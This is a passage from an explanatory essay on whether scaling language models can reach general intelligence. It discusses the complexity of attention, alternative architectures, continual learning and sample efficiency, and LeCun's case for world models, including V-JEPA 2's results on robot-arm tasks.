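4. If it has no such partner, every string scores −40 or lower. Even a million of them together have only about 0.2 percent of the extra key's weight, so the output is close to 0.

A much faster way to compute attention would therefore solve the puzzle much faster, and so solve satisfiability faster than SETH allows.

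The refutation of SETH removes only the satisfiability-based reason to think the puzzle is hard. Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, point out that the lower bounds still hold if the puzzle needs about n² time, an assumption called the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, notes that a fast method for the puzzle would give one for satisfiability, but that nobody knows how to turn a fast method for satisfiability into one for the puzzle, so the new algorithms leave the hypothesis open.

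The case for it is weaker than it was, though. SETH was a main reason for believing it, and *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) lists several related hypotheses that were refuted within weeks of each other, all by algebraic algorithms and with AI's help. The remaining evidence is mostly that nobody has found a much faster method, and that kind of evidence has proved unreliable this autumn.

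These results do not make any model faster. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time of the new satisfiability algorithms as 2^(c·n·log log n / √(log n)), where c is a constant. If c is 1 and the logarithms are in base 2, the exponent falls to half of n only once the formula has 2²⁵⁶ variables, more than any computer could store. OpenAI cautioned that practical gains would take "significant further research", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results*.

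The old bounds also ruled out less than people often assumed. They concern worst-case inputs, and *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (2026) explains that they exclude only very precise answers, except where the queries and keys contain unrealistically large numbers (as in the construction above). Cheap approximations that work on ordinary text were always allowed. Exact theory has not helped much with speed either. Huang and Chen found an algorithm that takes time proportional to about

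n^(2 − 2/(⌊d/2⌋ + 1))

where d is the length of a query and ⌊d/2⌋ is half of it, rounded down. For d of 2 or 3 that is nearly linear. GPT-3's queries have 128 entries, which makes the exponent 1.97. At a million tokens the saving is a factor of about 1.5, before counting overheads that would probably swamp it.

### What developers use instead

**Sparse attention** lets each position attend to only some of the earlier ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss alternates layers of full attention with layers that attend only to nearby tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses a small scoring step to pick 2,048 earlier tokens for each new token, then runs ordinary attention on those. The scoring step still covers every earlier token, but it uses far less compute on each. To isolate the effect of sparse attention, DeepSeek trained an experimental version with settings matched to those of its full-attention predecessor. Both scored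 85.0 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and the sparse model scored 89.3 percent on the 2025 AIME, against 88.4 percent for its predecessor.

**Linear attention** replaces the exponential of the query–key product with a product of two separate functions, φ(q)·φ(k). The model can then keep two running totals, S for the sum of φ(k)·v and z for the sum of φ(k), and compute φ(q)·S / φ(q)·z for each new token without going back over the text. The computation per token no longer grows with the length of the text. But the totals blend all the earlier tokens together, so it is hard to retrieve a particular one.

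The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a refined form of linear attention in three of every four attention layers of Kimi Linear. It trained this design and a full-attention one at several sizes, and estimated that full attention needed about 1.16 times as much computation to reach the same loss. MiniMax, another Chinese company, used linear attention in most layers of a model it released in January 2025, but returned to full attention for its M2 model that October. Its staff said the mixed design had matched full attention on standard benchmarks but was weaker at multi-step reasoning in larger models.

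**State-space models**, of which Mamba is the best known, replace attention with a fixed-size memory:

new state = A × old state + B × input

Mamba computes A and B from each token, so what it keeps and forgets can depend on the input. It resembles the recurrent networks that came before transformers, but its update is linear in the state, so two consecutive updates can be combined into one. Training can therefore process a long text in parallel, using the same pairing method that lets a transformer track a thousand swaps in ten rounds. The weakness is that the model must select what to store before it has processed the later text that determines what it needs.

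Most developers combine attention layers with Mamba layers. In 2024 Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia trained models of 8 billion parameters on the same text. Pure Mamba models did about as well as the transformer on ordinary benchmarks but worse on tasks that required finding information in a long input. A hybrid with only four attention layers out of 56 beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. This comparison is probably the most informative one here because it suggests that a model needs some attention but not much. Jamba, from AI21, has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, and Dubach reports that it generates text three times as fast as a comparable transformer.

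**Mixture-of-experts layers** keep attention unchanged and replace the feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token's vector to the few with the highest scores, so the model can have far more parameters than it uses for any one token. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. Dubach says that over 60 percent of the frontier models released in 2025 had such layers. In an earlier experiment, DeepSeek found that a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters did about as well as its conventional 7-billion-parameter model while using about 40 percent of the computation.

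**Diffusion language models** keep attention but drop the causal mask. Training hides a random share of the tokens, and the network predicts them from the text on both sides. To generate text, the network starts with every position hidden and fills in many at once over several passes. This can be fast; Dubach gives 1,479 tokens per second for Google's Gemini Diffusion.

LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, roughly matches Llama 3 of the same size. When its developers gave it lines of Chinese poems and asked for the preceding line, it got over 40 percent right, compared with about 34 percent for GPT-4o. When they asked for the following line, it got about half right, compared with about 83 percent for GPT-4o. LLaDA and Llama 3 trained on different text and different amounts of it, so their similar performance doesn't show which design learns more from a given amount of computation.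 It does show that a language model can work without a causal mask, at least at this size.

The companies that publish technical reports with their open-weight models often combine these designs. These four are from the second half of 2025:

| Model | Attention | Parameters | Used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Full and local layers alternate | 117 billion | 5.1 billion |
| Qwen3-Next | Linear in three of four layers | 80 billion | 3 billion |
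| Kimi Linear | Linear in three of four layers | 48 billion | 3 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2,048 selected tokens | 671 billion | 37 billion |

All four use mixture-of-experts layers and still have attention. Whether they are decoder-only transformers depends partly on the definition. Sparse attention, mixture-of-experts layers and looped transformers fit the usual one, while Qwen3-Next stretches it and LLaDA falls outside it. If a system like Qwen3-Next became an AGI, it would be unfair for sceptics to count that as a defeat for scaling, so the same-architecture reading should probably allow changes like Qwen3-Next's.

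### A cheaper transformer or a new kind of network

On one view, architecture work mainly makes computation go further, and the scaling trend continues regardless. Patel and Han credit model research mainly with making enormous runs possible. They compare the models of 2019 to a sailboat and today's to a container ship, which isn't necessarily faster but can carry far more without capsizing. In *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling*, Beren (2026) likewise rejects the idea that the field consists of finding tweaks that slightly lower the loss. In a companion post, *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, Beren (2026) argues that scaling became possible only after researchers had removed several obstacles, including optimisers that failed on large models.

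Even the arrival of the transformer partly fits this account. Its main predecessor, the LSTM, is a recurrent network that reads one token at a time, so a developer cannot speed up the work on one text by spreading it across many chips. But attention also made better use of earlier text. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a text as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones.

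The rival view is that a change as large as the transformer is still to come. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told students in early 2026 that he would bet there is "another new architecture to find", with a gain as big as the transformer's over the LSTM. He said that models are now good enough to help look for it. In March, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, took this as an admission that scaling won't reach AGI in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. He called it a significant retreat, since Altman had said fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

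Marcus's reading goes well beyond what Altman said. Altman was answering a question about which research area was undervalued, and he did not say that AGI depended on the new design. The talk was almost certainly his keynote at a Stanford hackathon on 14 February. According to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026), he told second-year students there that they would graduate into a world with AGI. In June he called betting against the scaling of language models "quite misguided", as The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* reports, though he granted that they seem much worse than people at very long tasks that need judgement.

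Marcus has a better case against the strict reading, which holds that no new idea is needed. The same month, OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to lead its architecture research, according to Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026). The hire suggests that OpenAI does not think only size matters.

Loss curves could settle much of this question. Researchers could train an old and a new design on the same text at many sizes. If the new design is only more efficient, it will need a constant fraction of the computation, perhaps a third, to reach the same loss at every size, and its curve will be the old one shifted sideways. If it learns better, the gap will widen with scale. For example, two designs might have equal loss at 10²² operations, with each tenfold increase in computation removing a third of the remaining distance to the lowest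 possible loss for the old design and half for the new one. The old design would then need about 700 times as much computation to match the loss the new one reaches at 10²⁶ operations.

Kimi Linear's factor of 1.16 looks like a small sideways shift. A difference in abilities could provide another kind of evidence. If transformers of any size earned no partial credit on some task, and a new design trained with equal computation steadily improved on it, that would be hard to describe as a gain in efficiency. Huxiu mentions one candidate task, keeping track of a changing situation, which a Google DeepMind paper says transformers do badly.

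Dubach cites a survey that found no non-transformer among the top ten models on any major benchmark. This partly reflects where the money went. In Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry's massive bet on transformer models may not be enough*, Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, complains that the industry is "betting everything on copying GPT". According to the article, the sums at stake also leave companies little room to try anything very different. But measuring the slope of a loss curve doesn't take a frontier budget, and a design with a much steeper curve should begin to stand out in runs that a university or a small company can afford. Nobody seems to have published such a curve, which favours the efficiency view. This evidence isn't conclusive, because MiniMax found a difference between two designs that appeared only in larger models.

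## Learning after training, and learning from few examples

The parameters of the major language models stop changing when training ends, a limitation that a new architecture might not fix. A model that has handled a company's accounts for six months has exactly the parameters it started with. Language models also need vastly more training data than people do. A system could have either problem without the other, though critics of scaling often raise them together.

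Continual learning means updating a system's parameters on data that arrives over time while preserving what it learned earlier. If a model scores 90 percent on a task right after learning it and 60 percent after learning several newer ones, its forgetting on that task is 30 percentage points. Sample efficiency measures how many examples a system needs to reach a given standard, so any figure for it depends on the task, the standard and what the system could already do. In in-context learning, the model picks up a task from text in its input without changing its parameters, so it loses the new ability when the text is removed.

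Continual learning and sample efficiency are separate abilities. A spam filter that retrains every night on millions of messages learns continually but has poor sample efficiency. A language model that can use an unfamiliar programming tool correctly after reading one page of documentation is sample-efficient, but it isn't a continual learner, because it will need the page again in a new session.

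### Why a released model's parameters stay fixed

Training a network on new data alone tends to overwrite what it learned before. Suppose a network with parameters a and b outputs a·x + b·y, and has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 1), with a and b both equal to 1. If we then train it only to output 3 for (1, 0), gradient descent raises a to 3 and leaves b unchanged, because b doesn't affect the output when y is 0. The network now gets the new example right, but outputs 4 for (1, 1) instead of 2.

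The network could have represented both facts with a = 3 and b = −1. Gradient descent didn't find that setting because the old fact no longer contributed to the loss. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, they first observed it in small networks more than 35 years ago, and it still affects modern language models.

Mixing old examples with the new ones fixes the toy network, and developers use the same remedy on language models, but they have to keep and reprocess a lot of old data. Other methods try to do without the old data and can work well on specialised models. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual learning on Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations over five years. The continual methods predicted better than ordinary fine-tuning or a separate model for each configuration,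 and reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40 percent relative to the alternatives. That is encouraging, but 25 versions of one prediction problem are far more alike than the skills of a language model.

Another workaround, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original parameters. It replaces a matrix W with W + BA and trains only the thin matrices B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have a width of 16, B and A together have about 131,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in W. LoRA suits small adjustments but not large new skills.

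Even if forgetting were no longer a problem, companies would have reasons to hesitate before letting models keep learning after release. If a model updated itself after every conversation, malicious users could teach it to misbehave. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has also pointed out that safety tests might no longer be valid, because the model would keep changing after it was tested.

### The objection from learning on the job

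Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast, gave the best-known version of the objection. His argument comes to this:

1. General intelligence includes getting better at a job by doing it.
2. Current language models don't get better at a job by doing it.
3. Larger-scale pretraining doesn't change that.

Patel thinks people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements, not because of raw intelligence. Most definitions of AGI count learning new skills as part of generality, which supports his view. Sutskever goes further and says that a human being is not an AGI in the usual sense, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He has in mind a system like a brilliant 15-year-old who can't yet do any job but could learn all of them.

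Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, objected on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that dwelling on continual learning is like building a career by fixing weaknesses instead of building on strengths. This is reasonable advice about what to work on, and Patel largely accepted it, but it shows only that scaling can produce something valuable, not that it produces general intelligence.

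Patel explains why current models don't improve on the job by imagining a saxophone teacher who lets each student try only once. After the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes detailed notes for the next one, who reads them before trying to play Charlie Parker. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes were. Patel did find that models improved within a session. When he wrote essays with one, its suggestions became good after he had rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but it started from scratch in the next session.

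The claim about pretraining is true, since making a model larger before release doesn't let its parameters change afterwards. The dispute is about whether a large enough model would need them to change.

In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed that human learning is different in kind. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning could also do. Models are worse at judging their own work reliably and at learning a lot from each update, but he considers these differences of degree, and models are improving at both. If he is right, continual learning depends heavily on sample efficiency.

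### Sutskever on how models generalise

Sutskever made sample efficiency central to his argument in Patel's November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". His example was a coding model that does well on hard tests but introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

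One explanation Sutskever offered is that companies design reinforcement learning tasks with the tests in mind. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does well, and most people would expect the second to have the better career. He thought a hundred times more scale would make a difference but not transform everything.

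The bug story is less convincing now that models complete long software projects and prove major theorems. But those achievements followed much additional training, so they don't show that models learn more from the same amount of data, as Chollet's definition of intelligence requires.

In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued from the same observation that either models will soon learn to use tools such as web browsers and spreadsheets on the job, which would make the companies' spending on practice environments pointless, or they won't, which would mean AGI is not imminent. A reader replied on Dwarkesh Podcast that practising in enough different environments might be how a model learns to learn. The reader proposed a good test of this, which is whether models trained in more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster after release, without further training.

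### Counting the words

In Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With sixteen waking hours a day, the total by age twenty is

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 20 ≈ 234 million words

or roughly 300 million tokens. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay arguing that such comparisons mislead, puts the training sets of leading open models at about 15 to 40 trillion tokens. That is 50,000 to 130,000 times as much. Patel says "close to a million fold", which is possible only with a training set of hundreds of trillions of tokens.

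The ratio doesn't directly measure how much worse the models learn, because they also end up knowing far more. No twenty-year-old can answer questions about tax law, organic chemistry and medieval Icelandic, and no person predicts the next token nearly as well. Counting what people see and hear would also change the totals a lot, but that data probably doesn't explain the gap, because people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent.

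Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, and the brain, with perhaps 150 trillion connections, may be larger than any current model. The scaling formula gives an estimate of how much this could help. For a model of Chinchilla's size, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, finite size adds 0.081 to the loss and finite data adds 0.075. With unlimited parameters the first term disappears, so the data term could rise to 0.156 without increasing the loss. Since that term shrinks with data to the power 0.3658, the training set could be smaller by a factor of

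(0.156 / 0.075)^(1/0.3658) ≈ 7.4

This still leaves about 190 billion tokens, some 600 times what a person encounters by age twenty. Patel does a similar calculation and gets a factor of about ten. He concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

The formula is unreliable this far beyond the models it was based on, and a reader of Patel's essay pointed out that a modest fall in loss could greatly improve how quickly a model learns from its input. Still, the calculation makes it hard to argue that bigger networks alone will make pretraining as sample-efficient as human learning.

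### What evolution could have supplied

Evolution, though, may have given people a prior, a set of built-in expectations that narrows what a learner has to consider. If so, it is unfair to compare a twenty-year-old with a network that started from random numbers.

Some of what looks like fast human learning is prior knowledge. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who altered a simple platform game so that players could no longer rely on familiar cues, such as keys that look like keys. Hiding the main visual cues about objects raised the time people needed to finish from under 2 minutes to over 20 and made their exploration almost random. A reinforcement learning agent, tested on a smaller game, was largely unaffected because it had never relied on what the objects meant. The experiment can't distinguish knowledge that people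 inherit from knowledge they acquire in childhood.

Patel doubts that much of it is inherited, because the genome is too small. Three billion base pairs at two bits each come to about 750 megabytes, while a frontier model takes up terabytes. Evolution therefore can't have passed down anything like a trained network, but it could have passed down a good learning method and the right drives, which is roughly what Patel suspects. A small prior can also replace a lot of data, as Newton's law of gravitation does in one line.

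Sutskever accepts that evolution prepared people for seeing and moving, but doubts that it did so for mathematics and programming, which are too recent. He argues that if people learn those reliably too, they must have a better general method of learning. The argument is good but not conclusive, since mathematics might reuse abilities that evolved for language or navigation.

Defenders of scaling can accept all of this and treat pretraining as the model's counterpart to evolution and childhood, so that the fair test would be how fast a pretrained model learns something new. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that such models often need only one example to learn a new notation. Patel answers that, even after pretraining, each new skill takes at least hundreds of human experts writing examples and grading criteria. The paper describes learning from the model's input,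 which can be quick, while Patel describes changing the model's parameters to give it a lasting skill, which takes far more data.

Computation can sometimes make up for scarce data. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system, practises inside a model of the game built from its own experience. After about two hours of real play on each of 26 Atari games, its median score was 1.29 times the human baseline. Every system tested scored below the human baseline on nine of the games, mostly those that require long exploration. The researcher Steven Byrnes objects that the imagined games should count as practice. That seems right for a comparison with people, but it matters less for a company with plenty of computing power and little real data. However, a workplace is much harder to simulate accurately than an Atari game.

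### Long contexts and written notes

If a model learns so well from its input, it might not need to change its parameters. Patel presents this reply fairly in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. A new employee may take six months to become useful, so perhaps a model could keep a record of those six months in its input.

Six months is about 1,000 working hours, which at 2,000 words an hour comes to 2 million words, or about 2.7 million tokens. By early 2026, several models could take in 1 to 2 million tokens, so a text record of the job would nearly fit. A model with 70 billion parameters uses 320 gigabytes of memory per million tokens, so the record would take up about 860 gigabytes. An hour of video takes about a million tokens, so a video of the whole job would take a billion tokens and 320 terabytes. By comparison, Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, a model of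 that size, has only about 0.075 bits of parameters per pretraining token. Learning from the input is quick partly because the model keeps so much detail, which is also why continuing for long takes so much memory.

Models also tend to do worse as their input grows. Amodei told Patel that a model can degrade if its developer trains it on short inputs and then runs it on long ones. That suggests training on longer inputs would help, but Patel suspects the degradation also shows that skills from short tasks carry over poorly to long ones.

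Written notes take much less computation. A harness can condense a long session into a summary, or save files that the model searches later. But a summary leaves things out. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would undo a hard-won improvement to his code after condensing the conversation, because the summary omitted the reason for it. Better note-taking should fix some of this, but it is less clear that notes can preserve a feel for what an audience likes, which people often can't put into words.

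In-context learning has clearly improved as models have grown. The best models reached their nearly perfect ARC-AGI-3 scores without changing any parameters during a game. However, scale is not the only reason for those scores, and the games are much shorter than a job.

### Getting the lessons into the parameters

Some researchers instead want models to decide for themselves what to store. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), from researchers at MIT, trains a model to write its own study notes:

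1. The model reads a passage and writes training text based on it, such as a list of implications.
2. A program fine-tunes the model on that text.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without being able to reread it.
4. The score is the reward in a reinforcement learning loop that teaches the model to write more useful notes.

The model answered 33.5 percent of the questions correctly after training on the passages themselves and 47.0 percent after training on its own notes. Its notes also worked better than training text from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. This shows that a model can learn to teach itself. But even after training on its notes, it got more than half the questions wrong, on facts it could have looked up in the passages. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a model could in principle change itself in any way that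 code can express, while this method only lets it choose the training text and settings for a fixed update.

Patel favours a different method, on-policy self-distillation. After a long session, the model with the whole session in its input acts as the teacher, and the same model without the session is the student, trained to make similar predictions. Nobody has to supply a right answer, and the student gets feedback on every token instead of one grade at the end. But the teacher's predictions must reflect the right lessons from the session.

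Google researchers have tried changing the architecture instead. Titans adds a small memory module that updates its parameters when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. A later design, HOPE, combines layers that change quickly with layers that change slowly. It beat standard transformers on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the work probably only makes a model forget a little less. The benchmarks didn't test whether HOPE could acquire new skills in real use.

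Cursor Tab, a commercial language model that suggests edits to programmers, does learn while in use. It updates based on which suggestions they accept, across more than 400 million requests a day. Its sample efficiency is poor, but it gets enough data because all its users give feedback on the same narrow skill. Patel wrote in mid-2026 that he had not yet seen a model learn different things for different users in this way, because one person's sessions don't provide enough data.

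### What company leaders say

In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Hassabis said that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". He thinks AGI probably needs one or two more big breakthroughs in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning, though he concedes that scaling existing ideas might be enough. He is sure that large models will be at least a key component of AGI. At a summit in India the following month, he again listed learning after release among the abilities that current systems lack for general intelligence (Asianet Newsable, *Google DeepMind CEO on AI safety, agentic systems at India summit*, 2026).

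Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that the problem is "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Sutton, now a co-founder of a company that builds agents meant to keep learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, but says that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

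These opinions tend to match what each person's company is building, so they are weak as independent evidence. Hassabis's view is more informative because he leans towards thinking a breakthrough is needed, even though his company has invested heavily in scaling.

### Which readings of the scaling claim are in trouble

Frozen parameters are a serious problem for the strict reading. That reading allows prompting, so in-context learning can count, but the model cannot retain a lesson that no longer fits in the input. Ordinary people remember what they learned at work months ago, so a base model would fall short of even minimal AGI.

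The same-architecture reading is easier to defend, because masked self-attention doesn't prevent developers from updating the parameters after release. Forgetting comes from how the model trains on new data, and Cursor Tab shows that updating a model while it is in use is practical for a narrow skill. But a general solution would probably need a new training method, so its success would be poor evidence that scale alone is enough.

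Scaling gets further under the system reading, because notes, search and long inputs can preserve most things people can write down, which may be enough for many office jobs. As Patel acknowledges, companies can also afford poor sample efficiency on common tasks, because they can train a model once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. Poor sample efficiency is a bigger obstacle where experience is scarce and nobody can replay it, as in building a business or winning court cases.

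For such work, the companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers find a better way to learn. Scaling could then lead indirectly to continual learning, even if bigger models never acquire it on their own. Patel gives even odds that by 2032 an AI will learn any white-collar job as well as a person does. A co-author of the AI 2027 forecast replied that automated research would bring that date forward to 2028.

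## Whether text is enough without physical experience

A model that kept learning on the job would still need some way to perceive the job, and much human work involves seeing and handling things. LeCun thinks that scaling language models fails for good at this point. He left Meta in November 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, a start-up that is developing an alternative. His argument runs roughly as follows:

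1. Text is too scarce and too narrow a channel to teach a learner how the world works. People and animals learn that by watching and moving.
2. By the age of four, a child has taken in about as much data through the eyes as all the public text on the internet contains.
3. Next-token prediction suits text, which consists of symbols from a fixed list. It fails on video, sound and sensor readings, which are continuous and noisy.
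4. Human-level intelligence therefore needs a different architecture, and enlarging a language model won't provide it.

In *World Models*, the slides for a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) also compares AI systems with people on everyday tasks. A ten-year-old can clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher without practice, and a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours, but AI systems that pass the bar exam can do neither.

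### Counting the bytes

The slides give every factor in the comparison:

text: 3 × 10¹³ tokens × 3 bytes = 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

child: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 optic nerve fibres × 1 byte per second = 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

LeCun used the same calculation in a keynote in September 2026. The transcript in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* gives 60,000 waking hours over four years, which must be an error, since four years contain only about 35,000 hours.

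*Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) records an earlier version of LeCun's comparison, in which each fibre carried 10 bytes a second, the text came to 10¹³ tokens, and the child received 50 times as much data as the text contained. With the new figures, the child receives only 28 percent more. The result depends heavily on the rate per fibre, which LeCun has changed by a factor of ten.

A bigger problem is that bytes measure storage, not information. A language model with a loss of 1.9 nats per token needs about 2.7 bits to encode each token, so it could compress the 90 trillion bytes of text to about 10 trillion. The child would still have received more information only if the optic nerve signal could be compressed less than elevenfold. Ordinary video can be compressed far more than that, but the retina has already compressed the output of some 100 million light-sensitive cells into a million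 fibres per eye, so it is unclear how much redundancy remains.

Even the compressed size of data can be a misleading measure of how much a learner can gain from it. Television static barely compresses, and nobody learns anything from watching it. According to LeCun's own theory, much of what a camera records is unpredictable detail that a learner should ignore, which fits poorly with an argument based on counting every byte.

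According to Le, LeCun answers that a system needs redundancy if it learns by predicting one part of its data from another. That is right, because a perfectly compressed file looks random, so no part of it can be predicted from the rest. But this answer changes the claim from one about the amount of data to one about the kind of data.

Two results suggest that the kind of data matters more than the amount. Meta's video model V-JEPA 2 trained on over a million hours of video, more than 60 times a four-year-old's waking life (though at low resolution), yet it is far less capable than a four-year-old. The robotics company LiberAI (2026) found that 10,000 hours of recordings from gloves that measure hand movements were better training data for a robot than 2 million hours of ordinary web video of people. If that holds up, an hour of data recording someone's actions is far more useful than an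 hour of video, a difference that byte counts don't measure.

People born blind are intelligent, which counts against the argument that general intelligence requires visual data. But they still have touch and movement, so their case doesn't show that physical experience is unnecessary.

### Why pixels are harder to predict than words

Suppose a pen standing on its tip is equally likely to fall left or right, and a particular pixel will be dark (1) if it falls left and light (0) if it falls right. A network that minimises squared error does best by predicting 0.5 for that pixel, which gives an expected error of 0.25, while predicting 0 or 1 gives 0.5. It therefore predicts grey in both places the pen could land, and the image blurs. A language model avoids this problem because it gives "left" and "right" a probability of 50 percent each.

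Nobody can list a probability for every possible video frame, though. A small colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has about 1.6 million bits, so there are 2^1,600,000 possible images. Much of what happens next also can't be predicted from the current frame. LeCun's example is a camera pointed at the corner of a room. The next frame may depend on whether someone outside the picture walks in. "The very idea of a generative model does not work in the real world," he said in July, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*.

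LeCun's claim that this approach "does not work" is hard to defend. Developers can represent an image as a series of patches, each matched to an entry in a learned list of patterns, and train a transformer to predict the entries one at a time, just as it predicts words. Diffusion models avoid the blur differently, by turning random noise into one sharp outcome instead of an average. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a single transformer, trained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data, that generates up to a minute of high-resolution video, and reports that it improves with more training computation. Generating convincing video is still not the same as predicting what an action will do. LeCun's objection also holds as a point about waste, since such a model uses computation on details like leaves and reflections that don't matter to the task.

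### Predicting a representation

LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of the missing data instead of the data itself. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained the video version this way:

1. A program cuts a video clip into small patches and removes some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the remaining patches into vectors.
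3. A second network, the predictor, receives those vectors and the positions of the missing patches, and predicts the vectors for the missing patches.
4. A copy of the encoder processes the complete clip and produces the target vectors.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and predictor to shrink the gap between prediction and target:

loss = average of |predicted vector entry − target vector entry|

If the exact position of each blade of grass is unpredictable, the encoder can lower the loss by leaving it out of the vectors. But the encoder could also reduce the loss to zero by giving every clip the same vector, which would make the model useless. This failure is called collapse. To prevent it, Assran and colleagues don't train the copy directly, but set its parameters to a slow-moving average of the encoder's.

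V-JEPA 2's encoder and predictor are both transformers. The model differs from a language model mostly in what it learns to predict, so "another architecture" in step 4 of LeCun's argument is partly another training objective. V-JEPA 2 also benefits from scale. Increasing the encoder from 300 million to a billion parameters raised its score on predicting a cook's next action from 32.7 to 38.0.

### Planning with a robot arm

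To make the model useful for acting, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and the arm's movements. This predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, takes the current frame and a proposed movement and predicts the vectors of the next frame. It is a transformer with about 300 million parameters and a mask that stops it from attending to later frames.

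To carry out a task, the system encodes a picture of the goal, samples 800 possible movements and predicts the result of each. It then samples new movements similar to those whose predicted results came closest to the goal, and repeats this ten times. It makes the best movement, then plans again from a new observation. Choosing each movement takes 16 seconds.

The team tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data, running ten trials per task in each. Octo, the comparison system, imitates recorded movements instead of planning.

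| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it down elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

Assran and colleagues also built a planner around Cosmos, a model that generates video. It took four minutes to plan each movement, even though it considered only a tenth as many candidates as their other planner, and it never completed a pick-and-place task. This supports LeCun's point about waste, but the Cosmos model was also much larger.

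The results are good for 62 hours of robot data but far short of what a ten-year-old can do at a dinner table. In the pick-and-place tasks, the system received two pictures of intermediate stages as well as one of the final goal, which probably explains why it did better on them than on grasping alone. The researchers also had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked. Prediction errors build up over longer plans, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.

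### What AMI Labs has shown

Meta developed V-JEPA 2. When AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, it had no product or research result of its own, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. In September, its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, described the company as in a "research and building phase" and declined to discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

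Several papers by its people address the weaknesses of the robot experiment. TuttoTech's *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) describes a design called H-JEPA, which stacks several JEPAs that predict over different spans of time. The top level plans towards the final goal, and its predictions become the goals for the level below, so a person might not have to supply pictures of the intermediate goals.

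Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) reports a theorem about when a version of JEPA recovers the real variables behind what it observes, such as an object's position and speed. The guarantee holds if those variables follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and the training data cover the possibilities evenly. With a simulated two-joint arm, recovery was nearly perfect (R² of about 0.95) when the researchers sampled the arm's positions evenly, but R² never exceeded 0.5 when the data came from an agent pursuing goals. This is a serious limitation because children and working robots spend most of their time pursuing goals.

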